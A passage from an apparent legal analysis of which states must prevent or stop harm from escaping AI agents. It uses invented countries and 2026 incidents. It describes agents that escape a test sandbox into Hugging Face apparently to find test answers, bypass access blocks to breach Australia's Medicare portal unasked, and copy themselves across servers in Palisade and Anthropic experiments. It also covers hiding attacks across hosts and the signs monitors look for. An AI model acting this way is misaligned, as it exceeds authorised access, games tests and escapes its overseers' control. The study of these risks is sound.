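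Encryption further limits what the cloud company can see. Customers routinely encrypt stored files and network connections. Some newer chips also keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it, so that even the company's staff cannot read it. Banks and hospitals want this protection, and a host that banned it would expose their data to thieves. The company could still see that a machine in Belmark was sending an unusual amount of data to a university in Corvia, though a backup or a research project might look the same.

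A customer can also divide the work among countries. The model that decides each step could run on expensive chips in Belmark, while a cheap server in Elmora carried out the steps and logged in to the port. The cloud company in Belmark would see encrypted text going to and from Elmora, and the connection to Dunmar would appear only in Elmora's records. Dunmar's investigators would trace the attack to Elmora and might never learn about Belmark. Each host would hold part of the evidence, and neither part would look alarming by itself.

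In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Brandt School Bulletin's *The AI Agent that Escaped the Sandbox*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that it had come from OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI may have known earlier, but a state whose only connection to the incident was hosting the servers would probably not have known until one of the companies told it.

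This makes it hard to prove that a host had constructive knowledge. Before it received a warning, Belmark could usually argue, with some justification, that a reasonable government would not have noticed anything. The defence is weaker if the cloud company had already reported strange behaviour by the same customer, or if the servers belonged to Belmark's own government.

The Brandt School Bulletin argues that regulators should set minimum standards for isolating test systems and limiting their outgoing connections, much as building codes require fire doors however well the occupants behave. This kind of prevention does not depend on reading a customer's work. A host could extend these standards to agents in commercial use. If the freight agent had been able to connect only to approved addresses, it could not have reached a university in Corvia. It might still have reached Dunmar's port,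 since a freight agent ordinarily deals with ports.

### Where the computing power stands and who owns it

A duty based on territory would fall on relatively few governments. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) studied nine leading cloud companies that together hold about 70 percent of the world market. They separated three questions that governments often treat as one: how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, what nationality of company owns the data centres, and what nationality of company supplies the chips.

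ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Only 33 countries had regions with AI chips, 132 in total. The European Union had 27 of those regions, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. In nine of the 33 countries, the chips were suitable only for running models, not training them. An agent can operate without training chips, so those nine countries could also host one.

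These figures count every region equally, whatever its size. The United States has a fifth of the AI regions but, by one market estimate from 2025, 54 percent of the world's data centre capacity. The census also leaves out small local providers and AI developers' private data centres, so the freight agent could well run in a country outside the 33.

Ownership follows a different pattern. Hawkins and colleagues found that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have domestic cloud companies running AI data centres on their own soil. A later paper, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. It recorded who operated each project and weighted the results by investment, as a rough measure of computing power.

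| Nationality of operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | negligible | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these account for almost half of the investment because they tend to be the largest sites. Richardson and colleagues add the 54 percent of world capacity inside the United States to 48 percent of the 46 percent elsewhere, which suggests that American law could reach about 76 percent of the world's computing power through territory or ownership.

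That number is a rough estimate. It assumes that a dollar buys the same computing power everywhere, and the researchers collected their data in 2024, before much of the recent construction. Chinese projects are also badly under-reported, which probably makes the American share look too large. The unidentified operators could make it look too small, since American companies account for about three quarters of the investment whose operator is known. Even with a wide margin of error, when a state hosts a large AI data centre, there is a good chance that a foreign company runs it.

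Many governments are trying to change this. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* describes countries that now insist on full operational control of cloud services, and in some cases majority local ownership. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets stricter European ownership requirements for more sensitive work. American companies have responded with "sovereign" products, which Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* says give customers' countries more control over infrastructure and data.

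Such policies also affect the duty of prevention, though governments seldom adopt them for that reason. If Belmark requires full operational control over the data centres in its territory, it can no longer argue that a foreign company stopped it from switching off a server.

### How a cloud company's own government can reach servers abroad

Suppose the cloud company that owns the servers in Belmark has its headquarters in Ferran, another invented country. Ferran did not build the agent and does not host it, but it can give orders to the company's managers. Ferran's police, like Arland's, may not raid the building in Belmark, but they can require an engineer at the company's headquarters to retrieve the records.

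The best-known law of this kind is the American CLOUD Act of 2018. Congress passed it in response to a dispute, then before the Supreme Court, over Microsoft's refusal to give American prosecutors emails stored in Ireland. Providers under American jurisdiction must now produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the servers are in the United States or abroad. Richardson and colleagues note that Chinese laws also require the country's companies to give the government data held abroad.

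The CLOUD Act would help investigators find out what the agent did, since an American cloud company could not refuse to produce its connection records merely because they were in Belmark. But the Act gives the American government no general power to switch off a customer's servers. The government would need another law for that, and the legal basis for its action might be as doubtful as that of Lutnick's order to Anthropic.

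Belmark may object to either kind of order. The Tallinn experts all agreed that the state where data is located has full jurisdiction over it, and some host states restrict compliance with foreign demands. Under the EU's data protection regulation, for instance, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data generally has force only if an international agreement supports it. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate with host governments before using cloud companies to regulate AI abroad. They also warn that a government that claims legal authority over a data centre may not control it, because control depends on the company's cooperation and the government's power to enforce its orders.

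American attempts to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers have moved slowly. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring identity checks. President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large models that could be useful for hacking. The department proposed rules covering both in January 2024, but they were not yet binding when Biden left office a year later. Trump then revoked Biden's order, removing the basis for the reporting requirement, but left his own 2021 order on identity checks in place.

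Identity checks would not have revealed the danger in the freight case, because they would have shown a genuine company from Arland renting chips in Belmark to move cargo. The reports on training would not have applied, because the agent was already trained. Identity checks are useful after an attack, when officials need to find out quickly whose account to suspend.

Once Dunmar's warning arrives, rule 7 requires Belmark to use the measures open to it without waiting to see whether Ferran will act. Belmark's officials can telephone the data centre themselves. If Ferran's government ordered the cloud company to suspend the account, Belmark might have nothing left to do.

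## What does a state owe when copies arrive on computers in its territory?

The cloud company in Belmark has a contract with the freight company and can look up which account to suspend, but the university in Corvia has no such customer. A program started on its computers one night, and its staff may first notice a slow research job or get a phone call from a foreign port. How seriously governments should take this prospect depends on whether AI systems can copy themselves to strangers' computers and keep running there.

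### Can AI systems copy themselves?

RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, splits self-copying into separate tasks, such as passing a financial firm's identity checks, renting computers from a cloud company, and installing a model on a new machine and keeping it there. On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

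*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Palisade, tested the whole sequence in one go, which RepliBench had not done. In each run, an agent had to break into a deliberately weak server, install a model there with the software it needed, and get a reply from the new copy. Leaving out runs in which the agent refused, Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, copied itself in 16 of 48 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36, although these two installed a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. Claude Opus 4, nine months older than Opus 4.6, succeeded in 2 of 36.

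One of Palisade's experiments closely resembles the freight case. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the first instruction.

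But the servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no defences and the expensive chips the model needed, and the agent had the server's location. Air and colleagues think finding such servers on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to self-copying outside the laboratory.

These agents also copied themselves on the researchers' instructions, whereas the freight agent did so unasked. There is less evidence for unprompted copying. An agent might copy itself because a copy helps it do its job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which agents work while an automated process keeps shutting down the services they have deployed. Air and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure, but they note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts.

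Copies may soon be able to run without data centre chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), by two Anthropic researchers, reports that a small model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also split a larger model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, where it ran slowly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). On a simulated network of eight such devices, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could manage single steps but not the whole process. Zhou and Freeman expect them to catch up by the end of 2026.

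Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the machines without passwords. He is right that the experiment is weak evidence of the programs' ability to break into computers. But Palisade tested that ability separately, and some household devices have very poor security.

Given these tests, any government with a cybersecurity office would find it hard to call self-copying unforeseeable. But the tests don't show whether a copy is on the university's computers tonight, and Corvia's duty to remove one depends on knowing that it is there.

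### A state can be victim and source at once

Corvia did not build, license or invite the agent. The university is a victim too, because the copy is using its electricity and taking computing time from its researchers. But the attack on Dunmar's port is coming from the university's machines.

Corvia's innocence is a good defence against blame for the copy's escape, but it doesn't excuse what Corvia does after finding out. Albania was likewise held responsible in Corfu Channel, although nobody proved that it had laid the mines.

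Judges have reached a similar result where no human caused the danger. In 1961 lightning set fire to a gum tree on a farm in Western Australia. The farmer had it felled the next day, then left it to burn itself out, although he could have doused it with water. A few days later the wind rose and the fire spread to his neighbours' land. In *Goldman v Hargrave*, the Privy Council in London, which still heard Australian appeals, held the farmer liable. It measured his duty by what he was able to do, and would have expected less of someone infirm.

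This is private law from one legal tradition, so it does not bind Corvia. Its logic still applies well here, because Dunmar's police cannot lawfully enter the university's server room, just as the neighbours could not lawfully go onto the farm with buckets.

States have accepted something similar for rivers. Under article 28 of the 1997 United Nations convention on international watercourses, a state must warn others without delay of an emergency that begins in its territory and take all practicable measures against the damage, even if the emergency is a flood with purely natural causes. The convention binds only its parties and does not cover computers, but it shows that a state can have a duty to respond to an emergency it is not to blame for.

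Corvia has a better argument under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which were designed for planned activities that a government can permit or forbid. Nobody applies for permission to run a stray copy, so the articles on assessment and prior authorisation are useless here. A court might also doubt that a program running by itself is an "activity". Corvia would still be the territorial state, and the articles on emergencies make sense without a permit. But Dunmar would do better to rely on the Corfu Channel rule, which worked against a state that had authorised nothing.

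### What Corvia would have to do

For one copy on one set of university computers, the necessary steps take little effort. Corvia should have the machines disconnected from the internet, find out which other computers the copy contacted, and tell Dunmar and Arland what it learns. Cutting the power would stop the copy fastest but would also erase whatever the machines held in memory, possibly including the copy's next target. If the copy were on a hospital's server, a sudden shutdown might endanger patients, so blocking the server's outside connections would be safer.

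Repairing the flaw that let the copy in may not keep it out. Scientific American reported that researchers had used a freely available model to build a prototype AI worm, a program that spreads between devices by itself, in an isolated virtual environment. The worm devised a separate attack for each machine, so one repair would not have stopped it. Corvia's emergency response team would have to keep monitoring the university's network for some time after the first copy was gone.

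Copies in thousands of homes would be much harder to deal with, since the police can't visit every home. Germany faced a simpler version of this problem in December 2024, when malware turned up on about 30,000 digital picture frames and media players. Its federal cybersecurity office cut the malware off from its operators without entering homes or seizing devices, by having internet providers redirect the devices' traffic.

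That method worked because the malware depended on instructions from outside. A copy that carries its own model needs none, so cutting off one distant server would not disable it. Corvia could still warn the owners, stop shops from selling the worst devices and order providers to block the attacks on Dunmar.

Complete removal may be impossible. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's advice to make systems harder to enter and to prepare for a world where such copies are "here to stay". Because due diligence is a duty of effort, Corvia would breach it if it stopped looking after the first ten copies, but not just because some copies survived.

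### What puts a state on notice?

For Corvia, as for Belmark, a precise warning from another government is the clearest kind of notice. The United Nations expert group that explained the voluntary cyber norms in 2021 expected a state that receives such a warning to acknowledge it and make every reasonable effort to help establish what happened. The group added that acknowledging a warning does not mean agreeing with it, which should make governments less reluctant to respond. Since 2024 the United Nations has run a directory of national contact points for these messages, so Dunmar would know whom to contact.

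A vague message that AI agents are active in the region would oblige Corvia to do very little. A precise warning from Arland would be more useful than one from Dunmar, because the company's records might show the transfer to the university before the copy reached the port.

Tracing damage to a Corvian address does not prove that the copy is running in Corvia, because it may be running elsewhere and using the university only as a relay. Corvia could fairly refuse to shut down a whole campus on this basis, but it could not fairly refuse to investigate. A plausible trace should oblige a state to check, and what it finds should determine whether it must disconnect anything.

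Public reports vary even more. Palisade's experiments put every government on notice of a general risk, which affects what precautions they should take, but the experiments don't locate any actual copy. If a newspaper reports that the freight company's agent has escaped but not where it went, Corvia should at least ask Arland for details. If a foreign cybersecurity agency then publishes a technical alert listing the files the agent leaves behind and the addresses it uses, Corvia's own experts should check the networks they already monitor against that list. If they still haven't done so after a week, Corvia's claim that it did not know would be a weak defence.

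Corvia might still notice the copies itself. Air and colleagues list the signs as very large file transfers, odd patterns of chip use, new programs serving a model, and network scanning. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert says that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. A copy would be harder to spot at a university with an AI department, where researchers download and run large models every day. Air and colleagues mention that this similarity to ordinary work makes detection difficult, and the agents in their tests also used several different methods to move the files. They cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion.

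On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs the agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff contained the problem within roughly an hour of discovering it. These agents were not copying themselves, but the episode shows how quickly a government body can respond to a problem on its own machines. A court could reasonably expect that speed from an institute whose job is testing dangerous AI, but it should expect much less from a university's computing department outside working hours.

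It also matters who knows about the copy. Albania's look-outs were part of the state, but if an administrator at a private university sees the copy and tells only the head of department, Corvia's government still doesn't know. The government can address this with a law that makes organisations report serious intrusions. The European Union's rules require many important organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours, but in that time a chain moving at the pace of Palisade's could pass through more than 25 machines if every break-in succeeded. To find out in time, a government would need a telephone line that is answered at night and a shorter deadline for this kind of intrusion.

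### Modified organisms and invasive species

Governments already have rules for things that multiply and cross borders without anyone's help. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 covers living genetically modified organisms, such as crops that resist weedkiller. It supplements the Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992, which also deals with invasive species. Neither treaty applies to software, and the United States has joined neither, so they can serve only as models.

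Under Article 16 of the Protocol, each party must take appropriate measures to prevent unintentional movements of organisms across borders, such as requiring a risk assessment before an organism's first release. It must also try to ensure that the organism has been observed for a period suited to its life cycle or generation time. For the freight agent, the equivalent would be a trial long enough to include the situations in which it might copy itself, such as when it loses access to a tool.

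Article 17 applies when a party knows of a release under its jurisdiction that may carry an organism across a border and is likely to do significant harm there. The party must notify the states that may be harmed and immediately consult them so that they can decide how to respond. The notice should describe the organism, the circumstances and date of the release, the possible harm and the ways to manage it, and should name a contact.

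The receiving state is mainly a beneficiary of this article. It gets the information and chooses its own emergency measures. The article does not expressly require it to destroy the organism.

Article 8(h) of the Convention on Biological Diversity goes further by requiring each party, "as far as possible and as appropriate", to keep out, control or eradicate alien species that threaten ecosystems, habitats or other species. It makes no exception for species that arrived without the state's permission, as most pests do. Guidelines adopted by the parties in 2002 put prevention first, then early detection and rapid action, and containment where eradication fails. Under the guidelines, each state should also recognise that it may become a source of invasive species for other states.

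The Asian hornet shows how a country can be both a victim and a source of harm. It probably reached France in a shipment of pottery from China, and entomologists first recorded it there in 2004. It ate French honeybees and then spread to Spain, Belgium, Italy and other neighbours. Britain has fought it since 2016 by tracking down nests, and inspectors destroyed 72 in 2023. France's neighbours seem to have treated the hornet as a shared nuisance rather than as grounds for a legal claim against France. The comparison therefore supports a duty to act against arriving copies more than it supports a duty to compensate other states.

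For AI, the two treaties together suggest a workable division of labour. The state that knows most about the escaped system warns the others, and the state where a copy lands deals with it. But Cartagena puts the duty to warn on the state where the release happens, which may not be the state that knows most. With a crop, the two are usually the same, because the people who know what they planted are in the same state as the field. The freight agent escaped from servers in Belmark, but the people who could describe it were in Arland.

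Speed is a larger difference. After a member state notifies the European Commission of a newly detected invasive species, European Union law gives it three months to begin eradication. In Palisade's tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. A small file might transfer much sooner on a fast connection, although installing and starting a model also takes time. The household copies that Zhou and Freeman describe would double only every few days, closer to the rate of a fast-breeding pest, and a government could take useful action against them within a week.

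A hornet also spreads to nearby places, so France's neighbours could expect it to arrive. Palisade's copies went from North America to Finland and then to India, so a rule that requires notice to "potentially affected" states would have to cover nearly every state.

Once found, a running copy is easier for Corvia to stop than hornets are for an inspector, because a technician can shut it down at once without using poison or harming other animals. But the same agent can return as a download, without crossing the border in any ordinary sense. In some of Palisade's runs, the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, although they could have copied them from the first machine. If the freight company had published its agent's weights, a person or another agent could download them again the day after Corvia removed every copy in the country.

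## Can several states owe the duty at once?

Under international law, several states can owe the duty of prevention at the same time, and each is responsible for its own failure to meet it. Corvia can shut down the copies on its own computers, but only Arland can make the freight company repair the agent or reveal which passwords the agent had. If only one of these states owed the duty, part of this work would be left undone.

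### Each state answers for its own failure

In 2001 the International Law Commission also finished articles on state responsibility for wrongful acts of every kind. Under article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may hold any of them responsible. The injured state may not collect more than it lost, and a state that pays keeps whatever right it has to recover money from the others.

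Article 47 covers only a single act that belongs to several states, such as a decision by a joint authority that manages a boundary river. Arland's failure to have the agent tested and Corvia's failure to disconnect it are separate omissions. For such cases, the Commission's commentary relies on the principle that each state's responsibility depends on its own conduct and obligations. Its example is Corfu Channel. The Commission said that Yugoslavia had apparently laid the mines, though the judges had not found this proved. It noted that nobody had suggested reducing Albania's responsibility for that reason.

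An injured state can also choose which government to sue. In 1989 Nauru took Australia to the International Court of Justice over phosphate mining that had damaged the island while Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom administered it together. Australia objected that Nauru could not sue it alone, but the court rejected this argument in 1992. The court left open whether Australia would owe all the compensation or only a share, and never had to decide because Australia settled for the full amount of the claim. The other two governments later agreed to contribute.

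A procedural rule prevents the court from deciding a claim if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that is not taking part. This would block Dunmar's claim against Corvia if Dunmar could win only by proving that Arland had broken the law, but not if Dunmar's complaint is that Corvia ignored a warning.

The court's 2025 opinion on climate change applied the same approach to a problem with far more contributors. The court said that an injured state may invoke the responsibility of every state that has broken its obligations, and may proceed against one without involving the rest. This answered some governments' argument that so many states emit greenhouse gases that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. The opinion is advisory, but this part draws on a 2022 judgment about war damage in the Congo, which the court described as "of general import". It is therefore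 fair to apply the reasoning to software.

AI is a harder case than climate change in one respect. The court could point out that scientists can calculate each state's share of global emissions, but nobody can calculate how much Arland contributed to a container's fall.

### How much each state would have to pay

Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, propose a rule that would spare Dunmar this calculation. It applies when the wrongful acts of several states contribute to an "indivisible injury", one whose parts cannot be traced to different causes. Each state must then make full reparation, unless its contribution was negligible, and a state that has paid may recover from the others. Dunmar could collect full reparation from Arland, which could then claim against Corvia.

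The proposal is attractive for victims, but its legal standing is uncertain. Six scholars drafted it, building on existing law without separating what the law already requires from what they would add. The Commission's commentary on article 47 neither recognises nor excludes a general rule of joint liability. The treaty on damage by space objects creates such liability, but no treaty does so for AI. In the Congo judgment, the International Court of Justice observed that a court should in certain situations divide responsibility for an injury among those who caused it. Dunmar could therefore win rulings against two governments and still be unable to collect full compensation from either.

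A reply, *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020), objects that the principles make the law more complex than it is. It focuses on the rule for a single act shared by several states, so it does little to weaken the principles where each government has failed separately.

Dunmar must also prove causation to get compensation from anyone. In the climate opinion, the court required a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful act and the loss, and refused to presume one. If several governments were careless, each can blame another for the loss.

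This defence often fails. If Arland had required a proper test, the company would not have released the agent. If Corvia had disconnected the university's machines in time, the cranes would have kept their safety limits. Either step would have saved the dockworkers, so the accident happened only because both states failed, and neither government can say that its own failure made no difference. Nollkaemper and colleagues call these contributions cumulative.

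Causation is harder to establish when prevention required both governments to act. Suppose Corvia could have found the copy only with a description from Arland, but Arland never sent one and Corvia had nobody on duty to read it. Arland can argue that nobody in Corvia would have read a description, and Corvia can argue that staff on duty would not have helped, because Arland sent nothing. Both are right, so under the usual "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the failure, neither state caused the accident.

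Nollkaemper and colleagues set that test aside in such cases and ask whether each failure alone would have been enough to cause the injury. Here each would have been, so both states are responsible. That seems right, because otherwise a careless government would escape liability whenever its neighbour was careless too.

Their example is a boat that left for the Italian island of Lampedusa in 2011 with 72 people on board, ran out of fuel and drifted for 16 days. Eleven survived. Several states, including Italy and Malta, had vessels in the area and received distress signals. The scholars argue that each failure to attempt a rescue would have been enough to cause the deaths. But a rescue by either country would have ended the danger, so the example fits the cumulative group better. It is more useful as a warning that when several governments share a duty and can act, but none has to go first,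 they may all wait.

### Which state should act first?

Under the simplest arrangement, every state with a tie to the agent has the same duty from the start. This follows naturally from the Commission's view that states with concurrent jurisdiction should all comply. No government could excuse its inaction by pointing to another. But equal duties don't prevent the waiting that left the boat adrift, and governments that all act at once can get in each other's way. If Arland makes the company cancel a password while Corvia's investigators are using it to trace the copy, the investigators may lose track of the copy.

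Placing the duty first on the state where the system is running would avoid the confusion. The Commission already gives territory priority where jurisdictions compete, and an injured state can often identify the territory from a network address. The rule suits a copy that has been running for days in one place. It is much less useful before release, when the people who could prevent the harm may be in another country. It also puts the heaviest burden on the government likely to know least about the system, and developing countries made a similar complaint after Bhopal.

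Another approach would place the duty first on the state that can act most effectively. This is sensible in an emergency, and it resembles how the International Court of Justice measured Serbia's influence over the Bosnian Serb forces. But governments may not agree in time on which state that is. The rule could also reward states for being unprepared, since a state that never trained anyone to find a running copy of the system could claim that another was better equipped. And it would make the United States responsible for a large share of the world's cases because so many developers are there.

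The duty could instead pass from state to state along with control. Arland would have it until the agent's release, Belmark while the agent ran on the rented servers, and Corvia once the copy arrived. Each government would know when it was responsible. But the company in Arland would still know how its agent works after a copy escaped, so the state with the most useful information would be the first to lose the duty. The rule would also create a bad incentive, because the worse a company guarded its weights, the sooner its government would be free of the duty. In the climate opinion the court also held that breaking an obligation does not end the duty to perform it, so a state that failed to prevent an escape must still do what it can afterwards.

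Current law comes closest to equal duties, in that it binds every state with a sufficient tie. Capacity is a better guide to the order in which those states should act, which varies with the task. The state that can inspect the developer should act before the agent runs, the state that can disconnect a copy should do so as soon as it knows where the copy is, and whoever learns of an escape should warn the others immediately. A breach in 2026 shows how important that warning is.

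### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 the American developer OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on health spending and drug subsidies.

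The agent broke in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. An early Associated Press report, carried in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), gave the date as 18 July, but the tabled documents put the break-in a month earlier.

The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, adds that the agent had bypassed repeated access blocks. Richard Marles,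 the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive". He compared the agent to someone climbing a fence that was not especially high, and said his concern was that nobody had asked it to.

Nobody noticed the breach for almost two months. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. They told Australia 29 days later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, by emailing an address the public uses to report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency's staff opened the email the following afternoon during a daily inbox check. They began validating the report after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

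OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Two days later, Australian time, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public, after telling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government. Albanese said there had been no "broader compromises" of the country's network (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. It also set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. An inquiry was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's own security agencies had missed the break-in.

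In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers on 6 October.

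Australia addressed all of these steps to the company. It is not known to have protested to the American government or asked why it had not prevented the breach. There are ordinary reasons for this, since OpenAI had the facts, the damage was small, and the United States is a close ally that does not accept a general duty to prevent such harm. Australia may also have raised the matter in private. Still, the episode adds no public state practice in favour of a home state's duty, because Australia treated the breach as a matter between itself and the company.

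A criminal prosecution may fail. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that the main British hacking offence requires a person to intend to get access and to know that it is unauthorised. How this applies to someone who runs an autonomous agent is untested. Australian prosecutors may face a similar problem if no OpenAI employee expected the agent to break in. A state's duty to regulate, however, does not depend on whether any employee is guilty.

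### Whose duty was it to prevent the breach?

The United States has the clearest tie to the break-in. OpenAI is an American company, and the American government has authority over how it tests its agents. The government also had the practical means to act, as shown by the Commerce Department's order restricting two of Anthropic's models, which was still in force on the day of the break-in. If OpenAI made the relevant decisions in the United States, the country owes the duty whether lawyers emphasise territory, jurisdiction or control over the source of the harm.

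The weak point is whether the United States knew of the risk. Nothing published suggests that American officials knew about this run in June. They could have known in general that agents sometimes bypass security to finish a task. But officials focused mostly on models about to be released to the public, and OpenAI had not released this agent. A system that examined models only before release would have missed it. To prevent this breach, the United States would have needed rules for agents that developers run internally with internet access.

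In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to HSF Kramer, the models were being tested on their hacking skills when they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the one tool that linked their sealed environment to the internet. They reached a machine with full internet access and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Over a weekend they collected passwords and access keys and spread through several internal systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face's announcement.

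That intrusion was more serious than the Australian one, but it raised less of an international problem because Hugging Face is based in the United States, so one government had authority over both the developer and the victim. Hugging Face caught the intruder itself, whereas Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI. A rule that relies on the injured state to complain first would have worked only in the Hugging Face case.

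The best complaint against the American government concerns the warning to Australia more than the break-in itself. After OpenAI identified its models as the intruders on 21 July, the government had good reason to ask whether they had broken in anywhere else. OpenAI's own review had answered that question by 12 August. If the United States had required developers to report such findings immediately, it could have told Australia that month.

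There is precedent for a reporting rule. As HSF Kramer notes, the European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. But the Act would not necessarily have helped Australia, because an intrusion that exposed no personal data might not count as serious, and the report would go to European authorities.

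A legal claim against the United States would still probably fail. Closing a statistics website is closer to an inconvenience than to the significant harm the no-harm rule requires. Under the Corfu Channel rule, Australia would have to show that the break-in violated its rights, and governments disagree about whether merely entering a state's server violates its sovereignty. The claim would be much stronger if the agent had disabled a hospital's computers.

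The host state is unknown because no published account gives the location of the servers that ran the agent. If they were in the United States, the host state is also the home state, so hosting adds no other government to the list.

Australia was the injured state and owed the United States no duty to protect its own portal. However, under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a tribunal takes the injured state's negligence into account when it sets compensation, so neglecting the inbox could have reduced Australia's award if damage had continued after 10 September. If the agent had used the Medicare server to attack a third country, Australia, like Corvia, would have had a duty to stop the attack once it had notice.

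### If the servers had been in a third country

If OpenAI had run the agent on rented machines in Belmark, a rule that puts territory first would make Belmark the leading candidate for the duty, although it could have done almost nothing to prevent the harm. The break-in took about an hour and reached the portal through a public page. The cloud company would have seen a research agent visiting a government website, which is normal. Limiting the agent to a list of approved addresses would not have helped much either, because a customer studying Australian health spending would have included that website.

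By the time Australia learned of the breach, the run was long over and Belmark had nothing left to disconnect. Belmark could still preserve the cloud company's connection records and hand them over, if the company had kept them for almost twelve weeks. It would be at fault if it refused a reasonable request for help, but would be hard to blame for the break-in itself.

Moving the servers would change very little for the United States, because OpenAI would still have chosen the same task and safeguards and could still have stopped the run. The American duty would cover the company's decisions, and Belmark's would cover what happened in its territory. Both duties would apply at once, but they would not be equally demanding.

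### If a copy had survived in a fourth country

Suppose that, before the run ended, the agent had also installed a copy of itself on the university's computers in Corvia, and the copy returned to the Medicare server every night. Corvia is the state that can end the intrusion, so territory and effectiveness both favour assigning it the duty. But Corvia doesn't know the copy exists. If the review by OpenAI's security staff also found the transfer, they have known about the copy since 12 August at the latest.

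If the duty passed from state to state with control, the American duty would have ended in June. The United States could have let the only company able to describe the copy stay silent for four weeks while the copy kept stealing data. If the states owe the duty at the same time, the United States must ensure that the warning goes out, and Corvia must act on it. Belmark must supply the records of the transfer, and Australia must repair the flaw and pass on the network address from which the copy connects.

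Corvia might need more than a warning. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July intrusion with commercial AI services, safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack code. The Stanford researcher Graham Webster says in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) that the company turned to openly available Chinese models instead. Hugging Face could run them on its own computers, but a small country's emergency team might not have the equipment. The United States could ask its developers to give such teams supervised access to suitable models.

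The table shows the actual case in its first three rows and the two invented changes in the last two.

| State | Link | Knowledge | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|
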